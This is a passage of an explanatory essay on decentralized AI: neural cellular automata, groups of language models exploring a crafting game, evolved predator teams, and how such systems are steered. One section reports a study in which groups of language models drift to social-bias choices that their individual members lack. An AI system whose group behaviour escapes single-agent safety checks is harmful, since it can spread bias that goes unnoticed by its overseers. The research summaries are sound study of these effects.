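Unlike a neuron or a brick, a single language model can already solve many problems alone. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) studied whether the pattern of communication affects what a group of models can discover. Six copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. Each copy started with air, earth, fire and water and had 200 turns to make as many of the game's 720 items as possible. The copies had identical weights and differed only in the record of past attempts in their prompts, which included their neighbors' attempts.

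In one arrangement, every copy received the attempts of all the others. In the other, the copies worked in three pairs and occasionally visited another pair for 50 turns. The second arrangement could help because some items require discoveries from separate paths. Making wool, for example, takes scissors and a sheep, and a group that always follows its first success may pursue only one. Separate pairs can explore both paths and later combine their results. Limited communication would preserve diversity, much as lateral inhibition does among growing neurons.

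The changing pairs did make more items, but only after the researchers made each copy's new items appear immediately in its neighbors' inventories. Without this, the copies were slow to take up each other's discoveries, and the two arrangements performed alike. Groups of simple agents that chose combinations at random also did better in changing pairs, so the result supports a general point about communication patterns but is little evidence about language models in particular. GPT-3.5 on its own explored the game no better than random choice, which is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

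Sakana AI also uses the term "collective intelligence" for systems that combine several language models, but in its best-known examples one component directs the others, so they are not decentralized in Risi's sense. In AB-MCTS, introduced in 2025, a search algorithm chooses which model to call next and whether it should write a new answer or refine an old one. In Trinity, a small model assigns roles to larger ones, and Conductor trains a model to write instructions for the others. Risi did not co-author the papers that introduced these three systems.

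### Biases that emerge in the group

A 2025 experiment that did not involve Risi comes closer to decentralized control. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues simulated groups of language models playing a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group, yet nearly all groups eventually settled on one word.

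To simulate large groups, the researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word for every possible memory. They then ran the game using those probabilities, after checking that the results closely matched games between the models themselves. The word pairs, such as "her" and "his", were likely to reveal social bias.

The group's preference often differed from that of its members. Sometimes interaction amplified an existing preference, and sometimes it created one, as when groups of GPT-4o agents that started out neutral between "White" and "African" came to favor "African". Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay". The outcome was hard to predict from the members alone. Individual agents had nearly the same tendencies for "her" and "his" in all four models,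 but groups settled on "her" in two of the models and on "his" in the other two.

Larger groups were more predictable but no less biased. Among the GPT-4o agents, the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the group grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

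Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning that the group's preferences differ from those of its members, not that the group pursues a harmful goal. Their groups consisted of copies of one model choosing between two words, a much simpler task than most practical uses of language-model agents. Even so, safety tests on a single agent would have missed these biases. Risi's physical bricks also reach agreement through local messages, but they were trained to agree on the correct label, whereas nobody had trained or selected the language models for the word their group settled on.

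## When does local control beat central control, and how can it be steered?

Risi and his co-authors have run or cited several experiments that directly compare a decentralized system with an alternative. The decentralized systems did better on some measures and under some conditions, but only one experiment, on hunting, compared them with a central controller. Risi concedes that decentralized systems are hard to control and train. His group has tried to steer them by giving their cells some information about the whole system.

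### Hunting in a team

In *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, Yong and Miikkulainen (2009) evolved teams of three simulated predators to catch one prey. The prey moved as fast as the predators and always ran from the nearest one. The grid wrapped around at the edges, so a team that chased from one side could never catch the prey.

In one design, a single network received the prey's position relative to all three predators and chose all three moves. In another, each predator had its own network, which received the positions of the prey and both teammates. In a third, each predator's network received only the prey's position.

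All three designs eventually produced teams that caught the prey from every test position, so the experiment measured how quickly evolution found a successful team, not how well the finished teams hunted. The predators that did not communicate evolved fastest. Those that shared their positions took more than twice as long, and the central controller took about 50% more generations still. The order stayed the same when every design had a network of the same size.

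The predators that did not communicate settled into fixed roles. Typically, two chased the prey around the grid while the third blocked its path. Each predator responded to the prey's movements, which its teammates had helped cause. This form of indirect coordination is called stigmergy.

*Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, a textbook chapter Risi co-wrote, concludes that compatible roles can be easier to discover than one strategy for a whole team, and that robustness of this kind is hard to find in a central controller. Yong and Miikkulainen tested robustness with prey that moved three times as fast and sometimes at random. The predators that did not communicate still caught the prey about half the time, more often than those that did. But the researchers did not test the central controller this way.

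The result also carries over poorly to NCAs, because each predator had its own network and could locate the prey anywhere on the grid. When Yong and Miikkulainen gave all three predators copies of the same network, along with their teammates' positions, only 3 of 100 runs succeeded. The predators all began by doing the same thing and could not easily divide the roles. Identical agents can do better in other tasks, such as the textbook chapter's example of a simulated defense of several cities, where they watched one another and switched roles as needed.

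### Designing game levels

Risi's 2021 essay also cites a comparison by another group. In *Illuminating Diverse Neural Cellular Automata for Level Generation*, Earle, Snider and colleagues (2021) trained NCAs to design levels for three simple video games. For a maze game, they divided combinations of path length and symmetry into slots and searched for a good generator to fill each one. A quality-diversity score measured how many slots they filled and how good the generators were.

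They compared the NCAs with decoders, which turn random numbers into a complete level in one pass, and with compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which calculate each tile from its coordinates. Both alternatives use information about the whole level.

| Generator | Passes over the level | Slots filled in training | Quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 50 | 4,584 | 860 |
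| CPPN producing one level | 1 | 4,959 | 424 |
| Decoder | 1 | 3,502 | 429 |
| CPPN producing many levels | 1 | 2,003 | 250 |

The NCAs had by far the highest score, but the single-level CPPNs filled about as many slots. Part of the gap in score comes from a bonus for generators that produce varied levels, which single-level networks can't get. The NCAs also revised each level 50 times, while the other generators made one pass. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of local rules from that of repeated revision. Risi wrote that definite conclusions would require a more exhaustive comparison in different domains.

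### Cells that correct errors

In *Evolutionary Implications of Multi-Scale Intelligence*, Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) studied how evolution changes when cells can correct their own errors. The target was a Czech flag on an 8 × 8 grid of cells. Each cell's state had four numbers. The largest of three set the cell's color, and the fourth was a hidden channel. Random noise disturbed every number at each of the 25 steps of development.

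Under the direct encoding, evolution set only the cells' starting states, 256 numbers in all, and the cells did nothing afterward. In the alternative, evolution also set the weights of a shared network of fewer than 200 parameters, which each cell used to adjust its state in response to its neighbors. A cell could change each number in its state by at most 1 per step. The researchers measured noise on the same scale, so a noise level of 0.25 means random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25.

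In a sample run at that level, evolution solved the task in 668 generations with the direct encoding and 428 with error-correcting cells. The direct encoding reached a slightly higher final score, 70.25 versus 69.

Over a much larger set of runs, the better method depended on the noise. Without noise, the direct encoding was fastest, because evolution only had to write the flag into the starting states. At noise levels of 0.375 and 0.5, it found no solution within 2,000 generations. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If nothing corrects them, independent errors with a standard deviation of σ accumulate over 25 steps to

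σ × √25 = 5σ

At σ = 0.5 this is 2.5, a large error for numbers that the simulation kept between −3 and 3, so even a flag that started out perfect would soon lose some of its colors.

At noise levels of 0.25 and above, evolution was fastest when cells carried out only about half of the changes their network proposed. Hartl and colleagues suspect that untrained cells acting at every step destroy good starting states before evolution can build on them.

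Error-correcting cells that could already make the Czech flag also learned other flags quickly, in as few as 10 to 20 generations. Learning the Czech flag from scratch took well over 100.

The direct encoding had no way to correct errors, so the experiment is evidence that correction helps in noisy conditions. It did not test whether local correction beats central correction, because no run included a controller that could compare the whole grid with the flag and repair it. Such models are also limited in what they can reveal about biology. In Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’*, the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley pointed out that natural evolution does not work toward a specific goal.

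### Why these systems are hard to control

At the end of *The Future of Artificial Intelligence is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling*, Risi writes that self-organizing systems are generally "less efficient, less controllable, unpredictable, and harder to train". He gives two reasons why they are harder to train.

In a decentralized system, no single entity is in charge, so an operator has no component to give orders to and can only nudge the system in the right direction. Risi quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who compares guiding a swarm to a shepherd driving a herd by applying force at a few crucial points.

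The other is that no mathematical model gives the outcome in advance. Even with some one-dimensional cellular automata, the only way to find out what pattern a rule produces is to run it step by step. A designer who changes the rule has to run the system again to see the effect. Developers of large monolithic networks also have to run them to learn how they behave, but an NCA adds many rounds of interaction between the rule and the result.

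Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that programming languages give people useful abstractions for instructing ordinary computers, but that researchers don't yet know how to create such abstractions for massively distributed computation.

The lower efficiency may be partly due to the hardware. Long-range connections use a lot of power, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Quanta Magazine that a computer built like an NCA would be "vastly more efficient". This is a prediction, as researchers still mostly simulate NCAs on conventional computers.

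### Three ways to find the rules

Evolutionary search needs only a score for the finished system, so it can work when designers know what a system should do but not what it should look like, as with the walking robots that Horibe and colleagues evolved. But it can get stuck, as it did on the Nordic flag. A small change to a shared rule affects every cell at every step, so a rule close to a good one may produce a very different pattern. The textbook chapter suggests that success depends on finding the right intermediate solutions.

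Gradient descent is much more efficient when a complete target exists, but it can't discover a new structure. It also needs a lot of memory, because it has to trace each error back through every step of growth. On a 64 × 64 grid with sixteen numbers per cell, a run of 96 steps produces about 6.3 million numbers, not counting the network's internal values. Doubling the grid's width quadruples the number of cells and roughly doubles the number of steps signals need to cross the grid, so the total grows roughly eightfold.

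These computing demands already constrain small experiments. In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022) wanted to train on runs of 96 to 192 steps, but had to split each run in two because of the limits of their graphics processor. In *Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduce the demands by running the cells on a coarse grid and using a second small network to fill in fine detail.

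Diversity search, the method behind the game levels, looks for many different solutions instead of one. It keeps the best solution found for each combination of features, and a solution for one combination can become the starting point for a better solution for another. Risi thinks this may suit self-organizing systems especially well because their search spaces contain many dead ends. Designers still have to choose the features, such as path length and symmetry, and define what makes a solution good. The search is also slow. Each of Earle and colleagues' main experiments ran for 50,000 iterations and took up to three days on a 48-processor machine. Risi calls more efficient exploration an important goal for future research.

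### Giving every cell a goal

Changing the state of a few cells in an NCA can set off a chain reaction that destroys the pattern. Sudhakaran and colleagues therefore trained the cells to respond to commands. A small network converts the chosen goal into a list of numbers, and the system adds these numbers to the hidden channels of every living cell at every step. Apart from this shared instruction, the cells still communicate only with their neighbors.

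In one experiment, the cells learned to turn any of ten emojis into any other. In another, they formed a salamander that could stay still or move in four directions. It was trained on a 64 × 64 grid, but it also followed a person's commands on a 192 × 192 grid. There it kept its shape for thousands of steps, along routes that were not in its training.

During the salamander's training, every cell updated at every step. When the researchers later gave each cell only a 75% chance of updating, the salamander still moved and kept its rough shape. At 25% to 50%, it lost part of its shape and moved only slightly in the right direction.

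In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, which Risi did not co-write, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) came closer to Kelly's shepherd by training a separate agent to steer moving patterns in Lenia, a continuous cellular automaton. The agent steers by adding or removing activity in small areas. A person can choose a direction and let the agent guide a pattern through a maze. The pattern still follows its own local rule, but the agent acts as a central controller from outside because it observes the system and intervenes to reach a goal.

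### Giving cells a starting pattern

Embryos rely on more than self-organization. In many species, the mother supplies molecules whose uneven distribution in the egg helps establish the body's axes. In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* (2026), Montero, Najarro and colleagues, including Risi, gave NCAs a comparable start, called a pre-pattern.

A separate neural network, the pattern generator, used each cell's coordinates and an encoding of the target image to set the cell's starting color and opacity (the pre-pattern). The hidden channels started at zero. The NCA then ran for 16 to 32 steps using local messages. Its cells perceived all directions alike, so they depended on the pre-pattern to tell one side of the image from another. Gradient descent trained the generator and the cells together on 20 handmade emojis.

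The resulting pre-patterns were coarse versions of the targets. More powerful generators led to better final images, but their pre-patterns were not much closer to the targets. Montero and colleagues conclude that a good pre-pattern starts development on an easier path to the finished image, though not necessarily closer to it.

They trained the system with a 0.75 probability that each cell would update at each step, then tested its robustness at probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75. Its performance barely declined. They compared it with a goal-guided NCA, which had no pre-pattern but got 48 to 64 steps to compensate. That NCA quickly diverged as its cells updated less reliably.

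A rough calculation helps explain the difference. On a 64 × 64 grid, a signal from the edge has to cross 32 cells to reach the center. If each cell updates with probability *p*, each crossing takes 1/*p* steps on average. Along a single row, the trip therefore takes

- at *p* = 0.75, 32 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 43 steps
- at *p* = 0.25, 32 ÷ 0.25 = 128 steps

A signal can arrive sooner by taking the fastest of many routes, but the goal-guided NCA had at most 64 steps. Cells with a pre-pattern start with positional information, so they depend less on long-distance messages.

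The advantage also depended on training with unreliable cells. When Montero and colleagues trained both systems with every cell updating at every step, both performed much worse once some updates failed. Performance fell somewhat less in the system with pre-patterns, but the difference was not significant. Its pre-patterns looked much like those from noisy training, which suggests that noise had changed how the cells used the information they started with.

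Another experiment tested how well each system could store multiple images. The researchers shrank both systems to about 1,400 or 1,500 parameters and trained them on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 images. Errors increased with the number of images in both, but much less with pre-patterns. When the starting state contains positional information, the shared rule doesn't have to work it out for each image.

Montero and colleagues call the goal-guided NCA purely self-organizing, but its cells also received an encoding of the target image. They did not receive a starting pattern with information about position. The tests left the pre-pattern intact, so they do not show how errors in it would affect the system. The researchers had hoped pre-patterns would make similar new images easier to reach, but they describe those results as "underwhelming".

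### Noise, global information and correction

These results complicate the explanation in Risi's 2021 essay, which emphasized redundancy and the absence of central control. A decentralized system can be fragile if it was trained without noise. When Hartl and colleagues let evolution set how much the cells corrected, most noise-free runs ended with cells that corrected nothing. There were exceptions, including one system that evolved without noise and later kept its flag intact for at least 25 steps at a noise level of 0.25. But designers who need robustness still have to train for it.

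Risi told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that unpredictability, such as random update times, is one source of an NCA's ability to regenerate, because it forces the system to develop ways of coping with disturbances. Biological systems are robust, he said, "because the substrate they work on is so noisy". Monolithic networks can benefit from noise too, as the fixed-weight networks in Pedersen and Risi's experiment did.

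The pre-pattern study also shows that some global information can make a local system more robust. The smart bricks needed global information too, because they relied on an encoded target shape to detect damage. In 2021, Risi had already described how best to combine local and global information as an interesting research direction.

A system with no single point of failure may also lack a single point at which to correct it, though this is an inference, not a claim that Risi or his co-authors make in these works. If all the cells share a faulty rule, repairing one cell leaves the fault in the rest, and its neighbors may undo the repair. The operator would have to reach every cell, as Moreno and colleagues did when they loaded their program onto the bricks over Wi-Fi. A goal signal lets the operator redirect the whole system from one place, but an error in that signal would also reach every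 cell.
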